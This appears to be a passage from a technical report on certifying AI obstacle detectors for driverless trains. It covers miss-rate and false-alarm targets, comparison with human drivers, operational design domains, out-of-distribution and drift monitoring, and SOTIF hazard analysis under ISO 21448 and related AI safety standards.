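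The project defined two such functions, one to protect passengers by detecting heavy obstacles such as trees, rocks, vehicles and landslides, and one to protect people on the track. Zeller linked the first to current German operating rules, which require the driver to keep the train from harm, and said the second was probably necessary for public acceptance. The distinction matters because a detector could find 99% of all obstacles while missing far more than 1% of the people.

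An approval can use both an hourly failure rate and a share of obstacles missed. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the equipment should have at least the same integrity level as other on-board signalling equipment and should deal with obstacles at least as well as the driver. The hourly rate then covers equipment that breaks, and the share of obstacles missed covers a working network that does not recognise a person.

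### Converting one target into the other

The link between the two units is the demand rate, the number of obstacles a train meets per hour:

misses per hour = obstacles per hour × share of obstacles missed

Suppose a train encounters one obstacle every 12 hours and the detector misses 1% of them. The detector then misses 1/12 × 0.01, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴, obstacles per hour. That is one miss every 1,200 hours, about 8,000 times the target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the target with a 1% miss rate, the train could encounter only one obstacle every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running.

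Accident records allow a rough estimate of a real demand rate. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, studied 921 accidents in one European region between January 2022 and January 2024. The region had about 700 train journeys a day, and they assumed that each lasted an hour and a half, which gives one accident per 870 hours of train running. They also estimate that drivers avoid roughly 12% of collisions. Counting those, a train met an obstacle about every 770 hours.

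That figure includes wild animals, branches and thrown stones. Collisions with people on the track were among the three most frequent types, each of which happened to a given train about once every one to two years. A train that runs seven and a half hours a day therefore hits a person very roughly once every 4,000 hours of running.

| One obstacle every | Misses per hour if the detector misses 1% | Share it may miss to meet 10⁻⁷ per hour |
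|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 830,000 |
| 770 hours (all recorded types) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4,000 hours (people on the track) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 2,500 |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100 |

On this network, a detector that met the safe.trAIn target would have a miss rate well above 10⁻⁷ per hour. The rate at which it missed people would be within the SIL 1 band, but its developers would also have to use the methods that SIL 1 prescribes.

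The true demand rate is probably higher, because accident records omit people who get off the track in time. Rosić and colleagues surveyed 68 train drivers in Serbia with an average of almost 22 years of experience. The drivers reported 53 collisions with people and 255 near misses, and at level crossings 69 collisions and 217 near misses. Many of these numbers are approximate, but they suggest that trains encounter people several times as often as they hit them. Including the near misses would raise the number of missed detections by the same factor. The number of deaths would rise less, since some of those people would have moved away whether or not the train detected them.

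The demand rate depends on the line as well as the train. The same detector could meet an hourly target on a remote branch line but fail to meet it in a suburb where people take short cuts across the rails. An applicant who relies on a low demand rate therefore has to justify it for the route and check later that it still holds.

### What is known about human drivers

If a detector has to be as good as a driver, we need to know how good drivers are. Railways record collisions but rarely record the occasions when a driver stopped in time, so Lahneche and colleagues had to infer how many collisions drivers avoid.

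They assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions and that a driver can never stop in time at night or on a curve. Every obstacle in those conditions then causes a recorded collision, which reveals how often obstacles occur. If collisions are less frequent by day on straight track, the difference must be due to the driver. Trains did 41.55% of their running in these good conditions, but only 33.72% of the 611 usable accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoided in good visibility is therefore

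1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%

The statistical uncertainty runs from 16% to 40%. The method assumes that drivers avoid no collisions in the other conditions, so the share for all conditions is only 12%.

These are the best figures available for collisions avoided in service, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold. Lahneche and colleagues counted track with a radius below 10 km as curved, but a driver may still see a long way on a bend close to that limit. If drivers avoided even 10% of collisions at night and on curves, the same calculation would give 36% for good visibility. People and cars are probably on the track more often by day, which would raise the figure further, while nocturnal animals would lower it. The study also did not account for train speed.

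Thomas and Conrad contrast this result with a simpler assumption, that a human makes 10⁻³ errors per hour. They consider the resulting target comparatively strict, and suggest that the evidence on avoided collisions is a reason to re-examine the driver as a benchmark. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the share of obstacles missed at a given hourly error rate depends on the demand rate. At 10⁻³ errors per hour, the driver fails on 1.2% of obstacles if one appears every 12 hours, and on 77% if one appears every 770 hours. Analysts also often give human error as a probability per task. Read that way, 10⁻³ would mean one failure in 1,000 obstacles, which is ten times stricter than the safe.trAIn target.

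In many of the other 72% of cases, the driver sees the obstacle and brakes, but the train cannot stop in the remaining distance. A detector with perfect recall at 250 m would also fail to prevent many collisions at high speed. The 1% target concerns recognition and the 28% figure concerns the outcome, so comparing them directly would make the detector look far better than it is.

Experiments can measure recognition separately. In the ATO-Sense project, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center put 43 qualified drivers in train simulators. Coloured cubes, 90 or 180 cm wide, appeared on or near the track about 800 m ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 of these reactions, recorded at train speeds of 40, 100 and 160 km/h, with the reaction time and distance to the cube for each.

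The published data omit the number of cubes the drivers missed, which is needed to check a 1% target. Tagiew and Balaji propose extracting it from the raw recordings or running new experiments. The drivers had also been told to look for cubes and met several on each run, so they were probably more alert than a driver who has seen a clear track for weeks. ATO-RISK produced a table of error probabilities for obstacle detection, but it used human reliability analysis, a theoretical method that Tagiew and Balaji describe as the least realistic.

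A German working group has been trying to agree on a benchmark for human train-driving performance, as a basis for specifying AI for automatic train operation. Its document, DIN SPEC 91516, is a type of specification that a temporary group can produce faster than a full standard. Thomas and Conrad described the work as under way in 2025. Tagiew and Balaji want to develop the document into a full standard, using the simulator results to help set its targets. With agreed figures, applicants would not each have to negotiate a separate definition of a good driver.

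### Is "as good as a driver" the right standard?

Rosić and colleagues argue from European Union law that replacing the driver should leave the railway at least as safe overall, a principle known by its French abbreviation, GAME. The Railway Safety Directive aims to preserve the existing level of safety, and regulators base the network's numerical targets on past performance. Rosić and colleagues see no strong argument for stricter certification. In practice, a much higher standard could keep a detector out of service even if it outperformed the drivers it would replace. Lahneche and colleagues likewise argue that expectations should be reasonable, since human drivers cannot avoid every collision.

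The safety target depends heavily on how assessors compare the detector with a human driver. At night, drivers typically notice a person at less than 60 m, so a detector could match them and still be of little use for stopping a fast train. Infrared cameras and lidar do not need daylight, and the public may reasonably expect a new system to use them.

An average can also hide a transfer of risk. Tagiew and Balaji cite Russian field experiments in which drivers noticed an adult-sized target at 323 m on average, but a child-sized one at 186 m. A detector might match drivers on average by detecting cars better and children worse. Comparing the detector with drivers separately for each type of obstacle in each condition would prevent this, but it would require far more data on drivers than anyone has published.

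Human errors also vary from driver to driver, whereas a whole fleet may run the same network. If that network fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, every train has the same weakness until the developer corrects it. A network and human drivers with equal miss rates can therefore pose different risks, and an authority might reasonably require the network to do better than the average driver.

Rosić and colleagues point out that accident statistics also don't show how drivers reduce the severity of collisions that nobody could have avoided. Tagiew has proposed a performance measure for automatic horns and brakes that could help predict the number of accidents for a given system and operating conditions. An authority could then compare the expected harm with and without a driver, which is closer to the law's purpose than measuring the percentage of obstacles missed.

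### A separate limit on needless braking

Neither 10⁻⁷ misses per hour nor a 1% miss rate limits false alarms. Recall is calculated only from occasions when an obstacle is present, so a detector that also triggers braking for shadows could meet the target. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal but give no number for it. Rosić and colleagues also require that obstacle detection not make rail traffic worse.

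False alarms can affect safety as well as punctuality. Hard braking may knock over standing passengers, and control-centre staff who deal with false alarms every day may start to doubt a real one.

The limit on false alarms needs a different unit from the limit on misses. Testers can count obstacles, but a clear track is the normal state, so a rate per hour or per kilometre is more useful for false alarms. The region that Lahneche and colleagues studied has about 1,050 hours of train running a day, so if each train made one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours, the region would have about one such stop a day. With a real obstacle every 770 hours of running, more than 40% of all emergency stops for obstacles would be needless.

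At one needless stop per 10,000 hours, the region would have one about every ten days, and needless stops would make up about 7% of the total. For a camera taking ten images a second, that rate is one needless stop in 360 million images. Adding a second detector to catch what the first misses can make this limit harder to meet, because each detector brings its own false alarms.

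## Stating the operating conditions and noticing when they no longer hold

A target such as missing at most 1% of obstacles means little until the applicant states the conditions in which it applies. A detector might meet the target on straight track at noon and fall far short of it in a snowstorm. Engineers therefore write an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions they designed the system to work in. The ODD determines which images the developers must collect and which tests they must run before approval, and when the train may rely on its detector in service.

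### What an ODD contains

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) came from self-driving cars. Railways had no standard for it when DIN (2024), the German standards institute, published a plan to write a specification. The resulting *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004; DIN, 2025) defines an ODD as the operational domain in which an AI system, or a feature of one, is specifically designed to function.

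The specification sorts operating conditions into three branches. The examples below come from *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025), which defines a very narrow ODD for a shunting locomotive in a simulated copy of the Munich North yard.

| Branch | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenery | The route from track 155 to track 112, with lamp poles and a few trees |
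| Environmental conditions | Clear sky, little wind, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. |
| Dynamic elements | Obstacles 0.5 to 3 m across |

Schäfer and Cichon add a heading for the task, which here is to drive to track 112 and stop without coupling to other vehicles.

Fraunhofer IKS distinguishes an ODD taxonomy from an ODD description. The taxonomy lists the conditions to specify, such as rainfall, and their units. The description gives the values for one railway, such as "up to 5 mm per hour". SPEC 99004 provides the taxonomy. DIN's plan excluded ODDs for individual routes and requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a danger area. An applicant who follows the specification must still choose and justify each limit.

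The specification also divides the work into phases numbered 0 to 10. Phase 0 covers the whole life cycle, and several later phases share their titles with phases in EN 50126, so a team can develop the ODD alongside its ordinary safety work. For example, a team might note in phase 2, on the operational context, that the route has heavy rain. It would then analyse the risk that rain poses to detection in phase 3 and write a system requirement in phase 4. It would make rainfall an attribute of the ODD in phase 5 and derive requirements for the software and sensors in phase 6. In phase 7 the developers would balance the training data and plan how to test and monitor the rainfall limit. Validation and deployment follow, and phase 10 covers monitoring in service.

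A narrow ODD makes the safety argument easier. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the AutomatedTrain project covers only shunting and stabling runs without passengers, at no more than 40 km/h. But a narrow ODD also limits when trains can run without drivers. An applicant that excluded fog would have less to prove, but the line would need drivers in fog.

### Arguing that the ODD is complete

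An omission from the ODD carries over into the requirements, the tests and the safety case, because engineers derive all of them from it. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiß, Zeller and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a way to define and maintain an ODD while collecting evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. The paper applies the method to a fully automated rail system in the safe.trAIn project.

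Fraunhofer IKS's final report on the project describes how the team built its ODD. The team first collected the planned system's requirements, structured descriptions of the railway, and ODD formats from the car industry. It used these to draft a prototype around one use case. In workshops, it then established what each group of specialists needed, and representatives of the groups reviewed later versions. The team turned the result into a machine-readable description, used it for selected development tasks, and revised it again.

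The institute's ODD Workbench software helped with the checking. It translates the labels on training images into the terms of the ODD and shows where the two overlap and where they do not. For example, it shows a gap if the ODD includes people in wheelchairs but no image has that label.

Such comparisons are good at finding inconsistencies and missing values, but they cannot find a factor that everybody has overlooked. If nobody thinks of low sun reflecting off wet rails, for example, it will be absent from both the ODD and the image labels, and the two will match. The evidence therefore supports the claim that qualified people searched systematically, but not that they found every factor. The word "sufficiently" leaves the assessor to decide when the search has gone far enough. Incident reports from the route would be a useful further check, since they do not depend on what the specialists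 thought of.

Even if an ODD is complete, some conditions inside it can still cause the detector to make errors. Hazard analysts call these triggering conditions and look for them separately. When safe.trAIn's analysts found that a person detector performed poorly in inner-city scenes, they suggested that the project might exclude such areas from the ODD. Excluding them would make the safety claim more accurate, but a regional train usually has to enter a city, and something other than the detector would have to protect people there.

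### Dividing the ODD into small cells

An average over the whole ODD can hide such a weakness. For trains, Thomas and Conrad recommend micro-ODDs, following a 2022 proposal by Schleiss and colleagues. The developer checks the training data and tests the detector separately in each small cell of conditions, so good results elsewhere cannot hide a failure in one cell.

The number of cells grows quickly. Take five factors with four values each:

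- light: day, dusk, night, low sun
- weather: clear, rain, snow, fog
- track: straight, curve, switches, level crossing
- distance: four bands
- obstacle: adult, child, vehicle, fallen object

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, one of which is a child on a curve in fog at dusk in the farthest distance band. Suppose the developer wants 300 independent tests of each combination. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so passing them all is reasonable evidence that the detector meets the safe.trAIn target for that combination.

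| Factors with four values each | Cells | Tests at 300 per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 307,200 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1,228,800 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 4,915,200 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 314,572,800 |

Many cells are also rare. If the four values of each factor occur in 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of encounters with obstacles, independently of one another, the rarest cell accounts for 0.02⁵ of encounters, or about one in 310 million. Even with a million recorded encounters, only 222 of the 1,024 cells would be expected to have at least 300 examples. Those 222 cells cover about 97% of all encounters, but a detector that missed every obstacle in the other 802 would miss 3.3% of obstacles overall, more than three times the target.

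All the trains in the region that Lahneche and colleagues studied would need about 2,000 years to collect a million real encounters, so developers have to stage or simulate most of the cells.

They can reduce the load by deleting impossible combinations and by merging cells that affect the detector in the same way, if they can justify doing so. They can also test only some of the combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 cells contains every pair of values from the five factors. But it contains only 16 of the 64 combinations for any three factors, so it could easily omit the child on a curve in fog.

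Schäfer and Cichon tried micro-ODDs on a small scale. They divided the locomotive's route into four sections, starting a new one wherever a switch or another track made the scene more complicated. In 56 simulated runs across these sections, they placed cubes of increasing size on the locomotive's own track or a neighbouring one. The detector they tested grouped lidar points into objects and contained no neural network.

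The runs exposed several faults. The detector was reliable only for cubes smaller than 2 m, because its default settings did not group the points of larger ones into an object. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track. The locomotive's map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points, so the calculated clearance envelope strayed from the real track on curves. With no obstacle present, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

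Schäfer and Cichon chose cubes because no list of real objects is complete. Cubes suit a detector that only checks whether something occupies the space ahead. They are a poor substitute for real objects when the detector is a neural network trained to recognise people, because a network that finds every cube may still miss a person lying between the rails.

### Deriving the ODD from data

Experts usually write an ODD as a set of separate ranges, such as speeds up to 120 km/h and visibility down to 200 m. Together, these ranges also permit 120 km/h at 200 m visibility, which the experts may not have intended. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from recorded data instead.

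In their method, each recorded condition is a point in a space with one axis per factor, for example speed, visibility and rainfall. A mathematical function gives every other condition a score for its closeness to that point, from 1 at the point itself down towards 0 far away. The method combines the scores from all N points into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a new condition scores 0.5 for closeness to one recorded point, 0.4 for another and practically 0 for the rest, its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition belongs to the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of valid conditions. If they also have examples of conditions that do not belong, an algorithm shrinks the regions around nearby points until those examples fall outside.

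If trains always slow down in fog, the data contain no points at high speed and low visibility, so the method leaves that combination out of the operational design domain (ODD). Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case, so its value for railways is still unproven. The type of obstacle is also hard to place on a numerical axis.

A more serious drawback is that the resulting ODD describes where data exist, which may differ from where the detector is safe. The method deliberately ignores how often a condition occurs in the recordings, so a single run through fog could bring that fog into the ODD. The ODD also stops being an independent check on the data. If nobody has collected images of snow, an expert's list can reveal the gap, whereas an ODD derived from the recordings would exclude snow. The method is probably most useful alongside an expert's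 ODD, with engineers investigating every region where the two disagree.

### Checking the limits on a moving train

An ODD protects nobody if the train can leave it unnoticed. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that one of the ten purposes SPEC 99004 gives for an ODD is to work out what sensors or data the system needs to detect that it is outside its limits.

Speed and position are easy to check, because the train already measures them. Weather and light need instruments and numerical limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives such limits for a self-parking car. It classes rain as heavy from 7.7 mm per hour and divides fog into five bands, the densest with visibility below 60 m. The car's software feeds current measurements into a probability model, which estimates how likely the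 obstacle detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The paper also uses simulated runs to refine the limits to cover combinations of conditions, so that the acceptable speed could depend on the light and the fog.

Trains pose an added difficulty because conditions at the front of the train may differ from those several hundred metres ahead. A roof sensor can register clear air while a fog bank hides the next curve. A train with a digital map could test visibility more directly by checking whether its sensors detect a mast at a known distance.

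Some exits from the ODD are predictable. If the approved route ends at a certain junction, the software can begin braking well before it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, a paper on road vehicles, likewise proposes strategies for avoiding an exit. The software can prepare less for a sudden snow shower or a dirty lens.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

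Limit checks cover only conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. An unfamiliar object can appear on the track when the train is travelling at a permitted speed in perfect weather. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the network's training data. Early methods used the network's confidence, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

*Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) presents PROWL, a method that does not depend on the obstacle detector. PROWL uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on 142 million images, to convert each part of an image into a list of numbers describing its visual features.

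Before the train runs, engineers list the kinds of object in the ODD, such as rails, masts and people. For each kind, they supply as few as five examples with the object's outline marked. PROWL averages the features inside each outline and stores the result as a prototype.

When a new image arrives, PROWL compares the features at each pixel with every prototype. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers have similar proportions. The pixel provisionally receives the label of the best match, and PROWL converts the similarity v of that match into a score for unfamiliarity:

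w = 1 − (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Suppose the best-match similarities range from 0.2 to 0.9 and one pixel has a similarity of 0.4. Its score is 1 − (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.71. This exceeds the default threshold of 0.55, so PROWL marks the pixel as unknown.

If the minimum and maximum come from the same image, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel always scores 1, even in an ordinary scene. That may be one reason the pixel results are noisy. A second program, CutLER, helps clean them up by outlining each object in the image without naming it. PROWL reports an object as unknown if most of the pixels inside its outline are unknown.

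Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured the errors on road images. For each test set, they took the threshold at which the method marked 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects, then calculated the share of all other pixels that it wrongly marked.

| Test set | False positives, pixels alone | False positives, with CutLER |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly (unusual objects anywhere in the scene) | 26.6% | 1.8% |
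| Fishyscapes Static (objects pasted into street scenes) | 20.3% | 8.2% |
| RoadObstacle (objects on the road) | 47.0% | 5.6% |

The outlines clearly help, but these rates are still high for a train. In a two-megapixel image, 1.8% is about 35,000 pixels. That figure doesn't translate directly into needless stops, because wrong pixels tend to cluster and many lie away from the track. Even so, only about one needless stop in hundreds of millions of images is acceptable for a train. The measure also sets its threshold using the correct answers, whereas a train must use one fixed in advance.

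The evidence for railways consists of examples without error rates. No public set of rail images with real unknown objects existed, so the researchers inserted objects into ordinary rail images. Fraunhofer IKS also used images based on recordings from a test site, where PROWL marked a person, a car and a shopping trolley on or beside the track. It also marked a small signal between the tracks. This was correct by its own rules because the signal was not on the list, but a train that braked for every such signal would be unusable. The institute adds that the prototypes came from real scenes and often did not resemble the dummies at the test site.

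PROWL cannot catch every obstacle the detector misses. If the detector overlooks an ordinary adult in daylight, PROWL may correctly classify the adult as familiar and raise no alarm. PROWL also relies on learned components. Christensen and colleagues leave neural networks out of their method because a learned monitor would need its own training, safety argument and ODD.

### Finding slow drift

Conditions can also change too gradually for any single image to look unusual. Vegetation grows, a camera lens wears and passengers adopt new kinds of scooter. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues call a significant change from the training data "data drift" and note that established methods for detecting it range from statistical tests to measures of the model's uncertainty.

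A simple test compares counts over time. Suppose a monitor marked 2% of images as unusual during validation. In a sample of 10,000 images from one day, engineers would expect about 200, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A count of 260 is more than four standard deviations too high and would justify an investigation. The calculation requires roughly independent images, so the sample should not include ten pictures of the same mast taken within a second. Engineers should also compare data from the same season, so that they don't mistake normal seasonal changes, such as the first snowfall, for drift.

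Fraunhofer IKS suggests that PROWL could help to reveal such changes. A drift alarm does not show whether the detector now misses more obstacles, because nobody has labelled the new images. To find out, engineers have to label a sample and measure the miss rate again. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that if the detector has become worse, retraining it also means revising the ODD, which is slow and expensive, and the new version may need fresh approval.

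### What the train does next

Fraunhofer IKS's *Railway AI Systems* recommends fail-safe protocols that return the system to a safe state when conditions depart from the ODD. The right response depends on what has changed. The train should brake for an unknown object inside the clearance envelope just as it would for a known obstacle, but it may only need to record an unknown object beside the track.

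If fog has shortened the detector's range, the train can slow down until it is able to stop within the distance that remains. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed for a detection range d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the earlier values of a 2-second delay and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the limits, rounded down, are:

| Detection range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
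| 250 m | 62 km/h |
| 100 m | 37 km/h |
| 50 m | 25 km/h |
| 20 m | 14 km/h |

Slowing down also takes time. If the range suddenly drops from 250 m to 100 m, a train at 62 km/h needs about 12 seconds and 170 m to reach 37 km/h. For most of that distance, it could not stop before reaching a person who appeared out of the fog 100 m ahead. The ODD therefore needs a margin, so that the train starts to brake while its detection range still exceeds its stopping distance.

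If slowing down is not enough, the train can stop. That removes the danger of hitting someone, but stopping in a tunnel or across a level crossing creates other dangers, and passengers with no staff to advise them may climb out onto the track. The software should therefore choose a suitable stopping place when it has time.

To get a stopped train moving again, a remote operator in the control centre could look at the camera images and take over the driving. This works well if the unknown object is something a person recognises at once, such as a plastic sheet, but less well in fog, because the operator depends on the same obscured cameras. Remote driving also needs a reliable radio link. SPEC 99004 treats it as a separate use case with its own operating conditions, including what the operator needs to hear.

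## Analysing hazards that arise when nothing is broken

A detector can miss a person even when the train is inside its operational design domain (ODD) and every part works as designed. For example, low sun can shine into the camera and wash out the part of the image where someone is standing on the track. No component has failed and the code contains no error, so neither a hardware failure calculation nor a code review would reveal the hazard. The car industry treats such hazards separately, under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and has a standard for it, ISO 21448.

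ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the equipment can do. The standard complements ISO 26262, which deals with electrical and electronic faults in cars and assumes that the function is safe if it works as intended. According to ISO, that assumption needs particular care where a function uses machine learning.

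### From a dark tunnel mouth to a collision

For example, a train is approaching a tunnel at 60 km/h in bright sunshine, and a person in dark clothing is standing on the track just inside the entrance. The camera sets its exposure for the sunlit landscape, so the person appears almost as dark as the tunnel behind them. The detector normally finds people at 250 m, but it finds this one only at 80 m. With a 2-second delay and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the train needs 232 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 52 km/h.

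ISO 21448 has a term for each link in this chain.

| Term | In the tunnel example |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The detector is poor at finding people who barely stand out from the background |
| Triggering condition | Dark clothing against a dark tunnel mouth in bright sunshine |
| Output insufficiency | The detector reports a clear track until the train is 80 m away |
| Hazardous behaviour | The train continues at 60 km/h |
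| Hazardous event | It does so with a person on the track ahead |
| Harm | The train hits the person |

The insufficiency is present on every journey but has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The radar works well on a straight road, but on a curve it detects a slower car ahead too late. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that the triggering condition for a missed obstacle includes the obstacle itself as well as circumstances such as the weather. A thousand runs past a tunnel mouth with no obstacle in it would therefore not expose the weakness.

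Analysts need to know whether the insufficiency is in the specification or the technology, because the remedies differ. If the requirement was to detect a person at 250 m "in daylight", the developers may have tested only on open track, and the specification needs to mention tunnel mouths. If the camera cannot record bright and dark areas in the same image, the limit is technical, and more training images would not help much because the network cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded.

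If the train also has a lidar that would have found the person in time, the camera's weakness leads to a collision only in combination with a weakness in the lidar. ISO calls this kind of weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency. Analysts then have to look for conditions that activate both weaknesses at once. Darkness does not affect lidar, but some dark fabrics return fewer laser echoes, so a dark coat could cause both sensors to miss the person.

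### Shrinking the hazardous areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person in a bright coat on open track | The tunnel mouth, once analysts have identified it |
| Unknown | An unusual hat that nobody tested and the detector handles well | The tunnel mouth, before anyone has thought of it |

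The aim is to make both hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers first describe the function, identify its hazards and set an acceptance criterion. They then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the known scenarios. Finally, they search for unknown scenarios, decide whether to release the system, and monitor it in service.

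ISO distinguishes the acceptance criterion from the validation target, which is the test result that would show the system meets the criterion. A criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, and the target might be an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. For a train, the criterion could be one of the performance targets already in use, such as 1% of obstacles missed.

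Once the developers know that the tunnel mouth is a hazard, they can modify the system, for example by adding an infrared camera, or restrict its function. A train that can detect a person only 80 m ahead can stop in time from 33 km/h, so it could slow to that speed before each tunnel, losing perhaps ten seconds. Another measure in ISO 21448, handing control to the driver, is not available on a driverless train, and a remote operator would see the same dark image. But a railway can put lights at the tunnel entrance, an option a carmaker rarely has.

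If the developers excluded tunnels from the ODD, the automated system itself would by default have to keep the train out of them, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

### Finding triggering conditions

The hardest part of this analysis is finding conditions that nobody has listed. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, note that ISO 21448 suggests factors to consider but offers no concrete method for discovering new ones.

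One systematic approach, which the standard illustrates in an annex, is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies it to an autonomous road vehicle. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers and the commands they give, then ask how each command could be unsafe. A train's braking command is unsafe if it is missing when a person is on the track, comes too late, ends too soon, or comes when the track is clear. For each case, the analysts work backwards to possible causes. A command might be missing because the detector overlooked a person at the tunnel mouth, or because the software placed a correctly detected person on the neighbouring track. A study of the neural network alone would not reveal the second cause.

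Adee and colleagues build a Bayesian network, a model of how known conditions affect the probability of a perception error, and use a hypothesis test to select scenes for experts to examine. The experts look for a condition missing from the model, add it and test again.

Suppose such a model predicts that a train's detector will miss the person in 2% of a group of 200 independent images, or 4 images, but the detector misses the person in 12. The probability of 12 or more misses is below one in 1,000, so the model probably omits a factor that affects detection. If the experts then notice that most of the 12 images show tunnel mouths, they have a candidate for that factor. They still need to confirm it on new images, because an analyst who checks 1,000 groups should expect about one to have this many misses by chance.

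Software can also generate scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a scenario counts as a triggering condition if a safety margin, g, falls below zero at any time during a simulated run. A suitable margin for a train would be

g = detection distance − stopping distance

In the tunnel example this is 80 − 232 = −152 m. The framework describes scenes as objects on a grid, which suits hazards caused by layout, such as a person hidden behind a mast. It would be less likely to find the hazard at the tunnel mouth, which is caused by the light.

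The remaining method is to run trains and wait for surprises, which is slow. Suppose 100 triggering conditions are still unknown, and each occurs on average once in 20,000 hours of running. Five test trains, each running seven and a half hours a day, would need about nine months to complete 10,000 hours. The probability that a particular condition has still not occurred by then is

e^(−10,000/20,000) ≈ 0.61

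About 61 of the 100 conditions would therefore remain unknown. Even if all the others were corrected, one of these would still occur about once every 330 hours, compared with once every 200 hours for the original 100. The unknown hazardous area shrinks slowly if it consists of many rare conditions, which is why the search continues after release under the standard. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring in operation.

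### Standards written for AI

ISO 21448 applies to any function that depends on complex sensors and algorithms, whether or not it uses machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI. Thomas and Conrad say it covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements.

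Its most useful addition for a learned detector is a life cycle for datasets. In the August 2024 draft, the life cycle runs from a safety analysis of the dataset through requirements, design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. For the tunnel example, a team would first consider how a gap in the images could cause the detector to miss a person. It might then require a minimum number of images of people in dark clothing at tunnel mouths, and later check the finished dataset against that number. The draft also covers retraining and renewed approval after release, and includes a sample safety argument for a trained network.

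ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies beyond cars. It builds on IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for functional safety, which uses safety integrity levels as railways do. TR 5469 classifies AI technologies by how far they can comply with existing safety standards, and their uses by how much they affect the system. Where a technology cannot comply directly, the report proposes setting acceptance criteria for three stages, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues summarise as acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it and producing outputs. An assessor could then check separately whether the dataset contains enough tunnel mouths, whether the trained network handles them, and whether the complete detector still does so on the train.

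TR 5469 also warns that continually adding new observations to a model can steer it towards common cases and away from rare but critical ones. Retraining on all of a fleet's recordings, including thousands of hours of empty tunnels, could make this kind of error worse.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Part 1 of a planned three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, and part 3 will give examples. ISO/IEC records show that the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published, so rail applicants cannot yet cite the specification's requirements.

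### How aviation differs

Aviation has chosen to limit what developers may do with machine learning. Since 2019, a joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing a document called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

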